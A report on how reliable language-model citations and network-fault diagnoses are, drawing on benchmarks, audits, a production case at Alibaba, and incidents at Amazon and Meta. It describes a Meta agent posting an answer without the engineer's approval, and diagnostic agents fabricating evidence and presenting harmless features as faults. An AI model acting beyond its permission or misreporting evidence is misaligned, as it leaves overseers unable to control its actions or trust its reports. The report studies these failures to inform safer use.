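Rao and colleagues also asked three models with search 2,177 questions written by experts and collected 168,021 web addresses from the answers. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 addresses per question, and 8.5% of them did not load. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only about 11 per question, and 4.2% did not load, so a longer list of links does not indicate more careful sourcing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall rate was 9.4%, ranging from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

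A working link may lead to a page that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models doing deep research and found that searching more deeply consistently lowered factual accuracy. Surface measures of citation quality stayed about the same, so a buyer who tested only the links would have missed the decline.

Models with search also make many errors in the details of references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes a test in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search, had to write full references for 931 papers, given each paper's title and first author. They got 92.7% of the fields right for famous papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models ran a search for over 97% of the recent papers, so the errors came mostly from failing to find the right record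 or copying it incorrectly. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the fields right for recent papers, while the other two got 55% to 57%.

Page-number accuracy fell the most, from 93.2% for famous papers to 41.4% for recent ones. This suggests that models may also get page and clause numbers wrong when citing new manuals, where engineers often need them.

### How far automatic correction helps

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their own answers to 435 of the expert questions. Among the links that the program could classify, the share it found dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of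 its final links were dead.

Correcting the details of a reference requires a trusted record. In the test with 931 papers, the researchers used a program to fetch each paper's entry from publishers' databases. They then had the model compare that entry with its own and told it to prefer the database entry if the titles matched. The share of entirely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The procedure corrected 52.3% of the wrong fields and introduced errors into 0.8% of the correct ones.

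The researchers also let GPT-5 and Claude query the database themselves while searching. Doing so corrected 43.4% of the wrong fields but introduced errors into 4.8% of the correct ones. This suggests that in an engineering tool, ordinary software should fetch the document's details after the model drafts its answer.

Neither kind of correction checks whether the cited source supports the claim. A model could replace a dead link with a working one that has nothing to do with the claim, and the score would improve. The database also helped little when the model had described the wrong paper, fully correcting only two of the 14 references in which several fields came from a different work.

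### What reaches print

Some fabricated references get past authors, reviewers and editors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Even before language models, some references failed to match any known work because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, though PubMed Central's share of that estimate is based on a 10% sample.

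*Fabricated citations* (Topaz and others, *The Lancet*, 2026) audited 2.5 million biomedical papers. It found that 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with 1 in 277 from early 2026. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

The results of these two audits differ more than they first appear to. Papers in the PubMed Central sample average about 51 references, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. The audit in *The Lancet* flagged far fewer in the same archive. One likely reason is that it covered invented titles whose identifiers lead to unrelated papers, which would miss a fabricated reference with no identifier. Zhao and colleagues' method may catch more of these, but it cannot show which references are fabricated.

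Both audits show that existing checks miss many hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, though arXiv's moderators do not set out to audit reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

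The audits do not show how often models are wrong. The share of published references that are fabricated is roughly

*s* × *f* × *m*,

where *s* is the share of references that authors take from a model, *f* is the share of those that are fabricated, and *m* is the share of fabrications that everyone misses. Suppose authors take 5% of their references from a model, 20% of those are fabricated, and 30% of the fabrications get through. Then 0.3% of published references are fabricated. The result is the same if authors take 30% from a much better model that fabricates only 2%, but miss half of the fabrications. Fabricated references can therefore become more common in print while models improve, simply because more people use them.

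People also make such errors without a model's help. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in about 0.9% of papers at AI and security conferences from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.6% in 2025. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and the researchers suspect it came from the "cite" button on a conference website.

Published citation errors can also weaken later checks. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite the works they list. A program that accepts any title it finds there would treat these references as real.

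### Citations to numbered clauses

Published audits of citations to standards clauses, vendor manuals and building codes seem to be scarce. Work on building codes has begun, with *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026), which concerns the construction industry in Hong Kong. The closest evidence with detailed results comes from law. Statutes, like technical standards, have numbered sections, many conditions and frequent amendments.

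Law is also where the newest models have had a large test. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, put 500 questions based on Thai court decisions to 33 models in October and November 2026. They looked up every section the models cited and left out those that their collection of statutes could not settle. These are the results for five leading models answering from memory:

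| Model | Sections checked | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,940 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4,489 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,995 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 | 1 |

This is a large change from the academic audits, none of which includes a model released after May 2026. Some of the difference is due to the task, though. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code has a section 1435, so a model that guessed a lower number would usually hit a real section, whereas a guessed paper title almost never matches a real paper. Guessed clause numbers in a long technical standard would also usually exist.

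Small open-weight models did far worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. Across all 33 models, most of the invented citations named a law that does not exist. A search tool brought the rate to zero or nearly zero for all 13 proprietary models and for two open-weight models from DeepSeek. Several of the smallest models rarely or never used the tool, and some of them still invented around a fifth of their citations. A company that runs a small model on its own computers to keep the version fixed should check that the model uses the search tool when needed.

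Finding the right section is harder than citing a real one. With search, the proprietary models cited 69% to 88% of the sections the court had relied on, but only 36% to 61% of the sections they cited were among those. Some of the extra sections may have been relevant, since the researchers compared each answer with one court's choice. A reader who opened every citation would still spend much of the time on sections the court did not use.

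*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests more directly whether citations support the claims they accompany. Across 15 models and 5,140 citations, only 1.6% of the cited rules did not exist, but 45.2% were real rules that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% of its citations correct, and Nemotron 49B did worst, with 23.1%. A language model graded the citations, and it agreed with a three-person legal team on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation in 91% of the cases the team checked. *Place Matters* (2025), which tested three models on the laws of Los Angeles, London and Sydney, found a similar pattern. Only 0.5% of responses named a law that did not exist, and the other hallucinations were non-existent provisions within real laws or false summaries.

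Citations to standards probably follow the same pattern, with few invented documents and many more wrong clauses. The warning about obscure sources in the academic audits applies at least as much to a vendor's release notes as to little-known papers. The audits offer little evidence about citations to a company's internal procedures. A public model has presumably never seen those procedures, so citing them correctly depends entirely on retrieval.

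### Citing a clause that has changed

A clause may also have changed since the model was trained or the database was last updated. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that half cite law that has since been amended or repealed. To measure the effect of such changes, they gave 13 open-weight models the correct section for each question, either as it stood on the day of the decision or as it stands now.

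On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, giving the models the current text lowered their grades by 0.45 points out of 10. On 331 questions where only the wording had changed, it made no difference. When the law had since been repealed, its absence from the current text lowered grades by 0.79 points. The strongest models' grades fell the most because those models relied more on the text they received.

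The researchers conclude that citation scores hardly reflect the problem, since the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on the 428 questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the citation score (0 to 1) and the grade (0 to 10) both fell by 4% to 5% of their range. Still, a program that checks only the section number will accept a citation to either version. An engineer has the same problem when a router runs an older release than the one the current manual describes.

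*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a very small test of whether language models can catch outdated clauses using a register that links each clause to its replacement. When some links were missing, the register listed replaced clauses as in force, and Qwen2.5 14B caught only 7% of the outdated citations, while a Gemma model caught 31%. When the register instead stated that it had no record of an amendment, the models caught 16% and 41%, though these figures cover only nine clauses. False alarms on correct answers also rose slightly.

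The models also made more mistakes when the register wrongly marked a current clause as replaced. Qwen rejected all nine correct answers that cited such a clause, up from six without a register, and Gemma rejected eight, up from four. A company that builds a register of its engineering documents should therefore keep it accurate and distinguish "confirmed in force" from "no amendment recorded".

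## How reliable the advice is in network troubleshooting

The studies so far support using language models to decide where to look first for a network fault, but not making a repair just because a model proposed it. One reason is that language model agents often report faults in networks that have none.

### What ShowNet's engineers thought of their chatbot

Over two weeks in mid-2025, the 105 engineers at ShowNet received 4,007 responses from their GPT-4.1 chatbot. They could rate each one as helpful or faulty, and did so 389 times. Nakamura and Eguchi report that 68.1% of the ratings were positive, but the share varied widely between tasks. The table omits five ratings that fit none of the task categories.

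| Task | Ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the status of devices | 61 | 77.0% |
| Explaining technology and commands | 84 | 70.2% |
| Reviewing configurations | 161 | 68.9% |
| Troubleshooting | 46 | 58.7% |
| Managing the project | 32 | 50.0% |

Troubleshooting takes several steps, and the chatbot was poor at separating them. One engineer asked for all links that ran the routing protocol IS-IS but had a maximum packet size other than 9,000 bytes. An experienced engineer would first list the IS-IS links and then look up the packet size of each. The chatbot tried to do both with one command per router, and got either an error or no clear output.

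Ratings also varied with the chatbot's sources. They were 61.4% positive for conversations in which it only searched documents, 73.4% for those in which it only ran commands on devices, and 79.1% for those in which it did both. This fits the idea that a diagnosis needs evidence from the device. But engineers chose what to ask, and easier questions may explain part of the gap, since status checks need device access and were also the best-rated task.

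Of the 1,427 commands that the chatbot sent to devices, 213 (14.9%) failed because of syntax errors. These failures did little harm because the router rejected the command and the chatbot could try another. Errors that nothing rejected were worse. For example, the chatbot listed tickets that did not exist and gave an IOS XE configuration for a router that runs IOS XR. When someone asked who belonged to the operations team, the chatbot had no list of members and gave entirely wrong names. It also often wrote faulty configurations for devices whose manuals are not public.

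The 68.1% figure is a weak guide to accuracy. Engineers rated only 9.7% of the responses and chose which ones to rate. The true share of helpful responses could be anywhere from 7%, if all the unrated ones were unhelpful, to 97%, if they were all helpful. The figure for troubleshooting is based on only 46 ratings, so even if these were a random sample, its 95% range would be about 44% to 72%. Engineers may also have rated wrong answers as helpful because they believed them.

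Only 43.8% of the ratings from the equipment vendors' specialists were positive, compared with about 70% of those from the other engineers. Nakamura and Eguchi think that the specialists, who got slides instead of a briefing, asked for things the chatbot could not do. One asked which product had a certain hostname. Specialists may also be better at spotting mistakes about their own products, in which case the other engineers' ratings were too generous. The specialists gave only 32 ratings, too few to settle this.

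### Finding a fault that is known to exist

In a benchmark, researchers break the network themselves, so they know the correct diagnosis. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents NIKA, which covers 54 kinds of problem in emulated networks, from dead links to overloaded servers. The researchers tested three models on 150 incidents. An agent had to report that something was wrong, locate the problem and name its cause.

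| Model | Detected | Located | Cause found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of problems caused by overloaded resources. When symptoms were indirect, it tended to give a vague explanation such as "link unstable", even when the counters showed corrupted packets or overflowing queues. As networks grew from about 11 devices to about 101, detection stayed roughly the same, but the agents became worse at locating faults and finding causes.

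Only 0.7% of GPT-5's tool calls failed, compared with 14.9% of commands at ShowNet. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the tools probably explain much of the gap. NIKA offers more than 30 documented tools with fixed inputs, whereas ShowNet's chatbot had to write every command from memory. A company can therefore prevent many bad commands without a better model. Diagnosis is harder, and even with these tools GPT-5 missed the cause of 45% of the incidents.

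Newer models still often fail to diagnose network faults. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 126 diagnostic tasks built from real maintenance cases, using recorded output from several vendors' devices. Some commands were unavailable, as they often are in practice, so an agent had to work out the fault indirectly. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it named the right device, part (such as an interface or a route) and cause. GPT-5.5 was correct in 47.6% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 34.9%, Qwen3.7-Max in 25.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 17.5%. The benchmark does not cover the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

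The experts who wrote the tasks also listed the checks needed to justify each diagnosis. GPT-5.5 ran 51.6% of them and Sonnet 5.5 ran 26.8%. Even when an answer was right, the agent had often not gathered the evidence for it. This measure is strict because it counts only the exact commands the experts listed, although they tried to exclude tasks that an equivalent command could solve. An engineer who receives a correct diagnosis without the checks has to run them before relying on it.

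*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors models make when diagnosing faults. It tested six open models, with 3 to 104 billion weights, in 48,000 runs on faults in two cloud applications. The models received the alerts and could get a map of how the components depended on each other. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, named both the right component and the right type of fault in its first diagnosis in at most 31% of cases in the simpler application and 3.5% in the larger one. These models are older and weaker than today's commercial ones, so the kinds of error are more useful than the rates.

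The researchers identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure and used GPT-5 to look for them in 3,073 records of the models' work. The failures included fabricating evidence (such as an alert that did not exist), blaming the component that showed the symptom, and putting events in the wrong order. The clearest warning signs of a wrong diagnosis were settling on one explanation too early, choosing evidence arbitrarily, repeating steps without progress, and keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. When any of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Letting the models investigate step by step often did not improve their accuracy, and it made the smallest models much worse.

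### Healthy networks and unreliable tickets

Every NIKA incident contains a fault, so an agent that always reported one would get a perfect detection score. Real helpdesks also receive complaints about networks that are working. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with such tickets.

The benchmark has 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks. In 80, the ticket correctly describes a real fault. In 24, the fault is real but the ticket attributes it to a healthy device, and in another 24 the ticket gives the wrong cause. In the other 72, the ticket reports a fault but the network is healthy. One of these tickets reports that a gateway drops out at random, although the gateway answers every test message.

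Three agents each worked through every scenario three times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. SADE used the same model but added playbooks and scripts for different families of faults. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, used GPT-5. All three had the same 22 tools for inspecting the network and a limit of 20 turns.

GPT-5 mini compared each diagnosis with the known answer. The main score is

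0.7 × accuracy of the diagnosis + 0.3 × quality of the explanation,

so a score of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of the diagnoses were right. Separate scores covered the proposed repair and the reasoning.

When a fault existed, the agents did very well, averaging 0.93 with an accurate ticket, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. A stopped program or a missing route leaves traces that an agent can find even when the ticket is wrong. The proposed repairs averaged 0.95 out of 1 for accurate tickets. These results are much better than GPT-5's on NIKA, perhaps because NIKA's agents started without a ticket and because the two benchmarks score answers differently.

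On healthy networks, the average score fell to 0.82. Claude Code reported a fault in 11% of the runs in which it gave an answer, ReAct in 16% and SADE in 24%. The agents usually established that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found a harmless feature of the network to present as the cause.

Tseng and colleagues also rewrote the 72 false tickets in other styles without changing the networks. The table gives averages for the three agents. "Fault reported" is the share of answered runs in which the agent reported a fault, and "no verdict" is the share of all runs in which it ran out of turns.

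| Style of the false ticket | Fault reported | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, with a suspected cause | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 35% | 19% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 47% | 22% |
| Hesitant, with no suspected cause | 31% | 11% |
| The same, in a demanding tone | 28% | 13% |

A confident mistake in a ticket was fairly harmless. If someone wrongly reports that a router port is failing, the agent can check the port and find that it works. A vague report such as "something keeps cutting out" gives the agent no definite claim to disprove. Identifiers such as addresses and device names explain only part of this, because over-diagnosis more than doubled when the ticket kept its identifiers and the only change was that the writer became unsure of the cause.

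Claude Code had the fewest false alarms with technical tickets but did worst with the vaguest ones. With those, it gave no verdict in 49% of runs and wrongly reported a fault in 74% of the rest, or about 38% of all runs. SADE's playbooks made it more prone to false alarms with ordinary tickets, but its results varied much less with the wording.

Real tickets are hard to obtain, so Tseng and colleagues wrote their own, which may be easier or harder than real ones. The agents also could not ask the ticket's writer a question, which a human engineer would do first with a vague complaint.

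### How many reported faults are real

An over-diagnosis rate of 17% may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how many tickets concern healthy networks. Let *b* be the share of tickets with a real fault behind them, *d* the share of real faults that the agent reports, and *f* the share of healthy networks in which it reports one anyway. The share of reported faults that are real is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

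Suppose a helpdesk gets 1,000 tickets and 800 of them concern healthy networks. Assume the agent always gives an answer and detects 95% of real faults, or 190 of the 200. With an over-diagnosis rate of 17%, it also reports 136 faults that do not exist. Only 190 of its 326 fault reports, about 58%, concern real faults, and some of those may still name the wrong cause.

If the agent found all 200 real faults, the share of its fault reports that are real would rise only to about 60%. With detection unchanged, the share would be 68% at Claude Code's over-diagnosis rate of 11% and 34% at the 47% rate for the vaguest tickets. The mix of tickets matters just as much as the over-diagnosis rate. If only half of the tickets concerned healthy networks, 85% of the reports would be real at the original over-diagnosis rate of 17%.

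The agent is much more reliable when it reports no fault than when it reports one. In the same example, it reports no fault in 674 cases and is right in 664 of them, or 98.5%. A helpdesk could therefore use it more safely to close tickets than to start repairs, provided that none of the ten missed faults is on the path of emergency calls.

For 95% of its fault reports to be correct in this example, the agent would need an over-diagnosis rate of about 1.25%. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low requires about 240 independent healthy cases without a false alarm. *FaulT-Bench* has 72, and repeated runs of the same cases are not independent. The 80% and 95% are assumptions for this example, but a company can estimate its own figures from closed tickets.

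### Benefits in production

Alibaba has used a language model to investigate faults in its cloud network, with measured benefits. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, BiAn, after ten months in service. In a typical week, Alibaba's older automatic rules repair 2,377 anomalies and leave 202 incidents for engineers. Monitoring software picks about six suspect devices for each incident. BiAn summarises the alerts from 11 monitoring tools, then uses them, the connections between devices and the order of failures to rank the suspects and explain the ranking. The engineers check the ranking and decide what to do.

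Alibaba had engineers of similar skill investigate the same incidents with and without BiAn. Those using BiAn found the cause 20.5% faster on average and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. In a replay of an older incident, BiAn identified the failed router in 28 seconds. The engineers who originally handled the incident took 22 minutes to find and isolate the router.

BiAn ranked the faulty device first in 95.5% of 357 past incidents, compared with 86.3% for an existing tool that picked the device with the most alerts. BiAn's accuracy fell below 90% for high-risk incidents. Replacing its Qwen2.5 model with one of four others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed overall accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

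These figures are far higher than those from *CTBench*, mainly because BiAn's task is narrower. It chooses from a short list that nearly always contains the faulty device, and the test did not require it to name the exact cause. Other software has already detected a problem, so BiAn rarely has to check whether the network is healthy. It also assumes that only one device has failed, and it cannot help with faults that trigger no alerts.

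A wrong first choice does limited damage at Alibaba. The engineers usually check several of the top suspected devices, and the researchers say most repairs applied to the wrong device are tolerable. The damage would not have been limited at Optus, where taking one firewall out of service cut off emergency calls.

A tool can save time even if it is often wrong. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent system for incidents in large-scale infrastructure that found the exact root cause in 45% of scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Incidents in which responders used it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. This is an association, so other differences between the incidents may explain part of the gap. But a time saving is plausible, because responders who check suggestions can discard the bad ones and still benefit from the good ones.

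### Which errors a citation, a test or an abstention would have caught

Citations, tests and abstention could each have prevented some of these errors.

| Error | Citation | Test | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent tickets | Yes, if a program looks up each number | No | Only if the model was uncertain |
| IOS XE commands for an IOS XR router | Yes, if it gives the product scope | Yes, a syntax check | Unlikely if the model was confident |
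| Invalid `show` commands | Yes, if the manual is available | Yes, the router rejects them | Perhaps |
| "Link unstable" as the cause | No, the link really is unstable | Yes, if the repair fails on a copy | Perhaps |
| A fault in a healthy network | No, the condition it cites is real | Yes, if someone tests for the reported symptom | Partly, by avoiding a needless repair |

A program that checks cited alerts and log lines against the records would also catch the fabricated evidence that Riddell and colleagues describe. It would miss errors that occur when a model settles on one explanation too early, because all the evidence the model cites may be genuine. PROBE's wrong diagnoses from real Wi-Fi frames were errors of this kind.

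*FaulT-Bench* shows this limit most clearly. On healthy networks, SADE's reasoning scored highest of the three agents for being well supported and complete, yet SADE also raised the most false alarms with the original tickets. Its evidence was real but did not show that anything was broken.

Documents can lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) argues that complete documentation describes how a system should work, which often does not explain why it failed. An agent with such documents can give a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and an engineer who opens the cited page will find an accurate description of the design. The paper proposes retrieving records of past incidents that keep the symptom, its cause and its solution together.

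When the network is healthy, abstention helps only partly, because "I don't know" leaves the engineer to do the whole investigation. The useful answer is "I tested the gateway and found no fault", which needs its own evidence. An agent could justify that answer by testing for the reported symptom first. If the symptom is absent, the agent should say so and ask the user for a time or an address before looking for other causes. This rule works poorly for intermittent faults, because a gateway that fails for a few seconds each hour will pass most short tests. For those faults, the agent would need to keep monitoring and leave the ticket open.

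Testing has therefore worked best against the errors that matter most in diagnosis, but someone has to choose the right test. Running a proposed change in an emulator may show that it is harmless without showing that it fixes the problem. A more useful test is to reproduce the problem in the emulator, apply the change and see whether the problem goes away. Engineers still have to check the live network for hardware faults and other problems that an emulator cannot reproduce.

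Engineers also need to see what an agent did not check. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an assistant for software running on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers. The assistant labels each piece of evidence in its reports by source, such as the original alert, a written procedure or a similar past incident. The reports also include a section on how complete the evidence is, but engineers have to click to open it.

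## Whether engineers catch wrong answers

Few engineers are likely to open the sources behind a language model's answer. In studies of chatbots and AI search, people seldom did, and they trusted an answer more when it cited sources. Hardly any of those people were engineers, and professionals seem to check better when the task comes from their own job. But in two incidents in March 2026, staff at large technology companies acted on wrong answers without checking them enough.

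Under all four views of what makes these tools trustworthy, people still do some of the checking. Someone has to read the cited clause, choose what to test, approve the change, and notice when a model answered but should have abstained. The main danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

### The case for relying on the engineer

An engineer who has run a network for years knows things that no manual contains, such as which firewall carries emergency calls and which diagram is out of date. Training also gives engineers a sense of what is plausible. If a chatbot says that a power line can carry ten times its usual load, an electrical engineer will doubt the figure before looking for its source. Engineers have always worked with flawed manuals and fallible colleagues, so they are used to comparing a procedure with the equipment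 and asking people how they know something, and on this view a chatbot is another doubtful source to check in the same way.

Research gives this argument some support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs. Of the nine that found bias, five used workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answers and good reason to hurry. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias.

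*Mishandling AI tools puts engineers at risk for ethics violations* (Hoke, 2025) discusses Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. The system had faults, but Hoke knows of no reports that it harmed a patient, and credits practitioners who weighed its advice against their own judgement. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no patient was harmed, because a doctor who followed a bad recommendation might never have found out.

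Fewer engineers may also have trained judgement in future. Structure magazine's *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* asks whether early-career engineers will still develop it, as it has traditionally come from working on many projects and living with the consequences. Someone who has always asked a chatbot for the command may not notice when the chatbot gives a wrong one.

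### What professional bodies require

Licensed engineers also have a legal reason to check. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) says that engineers are personally responsible for their work and cannot delegate that responsibility to tools. PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, warns in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers cannot blame software in disciplinary proceedings. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that nobody can hold AI accountable. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, also leaves responsibility with the licensed engineer.

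Regulators differ on how much checking this responsibility requires. APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers in Alberta to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm they are accurate and appropriate. PEGNL asks for more because nobody can inspect the logic of most language models. It expects engineers to review the output independently before relying on it, and to document and assess any sources the tool retrieves. PEGNL's approach seems better suited to language models because a chatbot, unlike a calculator, may answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

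The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to be able to reproduce AI output without using AI. An engineer can easily do this for a looked-up clause by opening the standard, but reproducing a diagnosis based on hundreds of log files could take as long as doing the whole job by hand.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a ruling by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), shows how unevenly one person can check AI output. An experienced environmental engineer used AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review, perhaps because the engineer was less confident about writing than about technical work. The client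 then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board ruled that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and that sealing the plans after so little oversight was unethical.

These rules give engineers a reason to check, but they do not make errors easier to see. They also apply only to licensed professionals, and many people who configure networks do not need a licence.

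### Advice from an outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site and app had several outages in early March 2026. Amazon said publicly that in one of the incidents, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say what the advice was or which outage it contributed to.

*After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica, cites a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times later found that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Roytburg also reports four high-severity incidents in a week,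 one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. More than 22,000 people reported trouble during an outage that month, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, and Amazon attributed the outage at the time to a software deployment.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that the incidents were unrelated to one another, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims. The newspaper's initial story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing such a rule. Roytburg cites a CNBC report of an internal note promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Both accounts could be true, because Amazon could add checks for critical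 systems without a special rule for AI.

Amazon also maintains that the cause of the wiki incident was unrelated to AI, arguing that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. That explains the extent of the damage, but not why the engineer made the mistake. Either better advice or a tighter limit on how far a mistake could spread would have helped.

### A wrong answer on a forum at Meta

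That month, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, according to The Information, which broke the story. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an employee acted on the inaccurate answer. As a result, unauthorised staff had access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

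Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Clayton stressed that the agent had only given an answer, and that a person could also have given bad advice. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". The advice may not fully explain the incident, because Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions further, unspecified issues in Meta's internal report.

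Clayton's comparison is partly fair, because colleagues also post bad advice, and the same check before a change would catch it whoever wrote it. But The Verge replies that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it. People on a company forum also often know which colleagues to trust on which subjects, but they don't have that knowledge about an agent's answer to a new question. The employee made the mistake even though a footer identified the post as a bot's and their own reply showed that they knew this.

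Neither company has published enough detail to show which checks its staff skipped. Judging from the outline of each incident, though, a check at any of several steps could have stopped it or limited the damage.

| Step | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool answers | The wiki's owner removes the old page or marks it as outdated | The agent has no permission to post by itself |
| When the answer appears | The tool shows the page and its date, and the engineer looks for a newer one | The engineer reads the draft and tests it before posting |
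| Before the change | The engineer tries the advice on a test system | The employee checks on a copy that an unauthorised account still cannot open the data |
| After the change | Software limits how far a mistake can spread | An automatic access test fails and reverses the change |

The check just before the change is probably the most reliable, because it does not depend on who gave the advice or how old the source was.

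### How often people open the sources

A link to the old wiki page would have helped Amazon's engineer only if the engineer had opened it, and web users rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages, and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The researchers counted only the first three cited sources, and most of the searches presumably had low stakes.

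People asked to judge an answer's accuracy seem to look at more sources, but still not many. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate answers from nine chatbots without telling them to look at the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

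Users of AI tools for scientific research resemble engineers more closely. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users clicked on links in at least 15% of one tool's reports. For another tool, the average click rate was 5.5% for reports that a language model judged good and 3.8% for those it judged poor. Many of the clicks probably reflected interest, because if people had clicked mainly to check the reports, the poor ones should have received more clicks.

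### Whether citations raise trust

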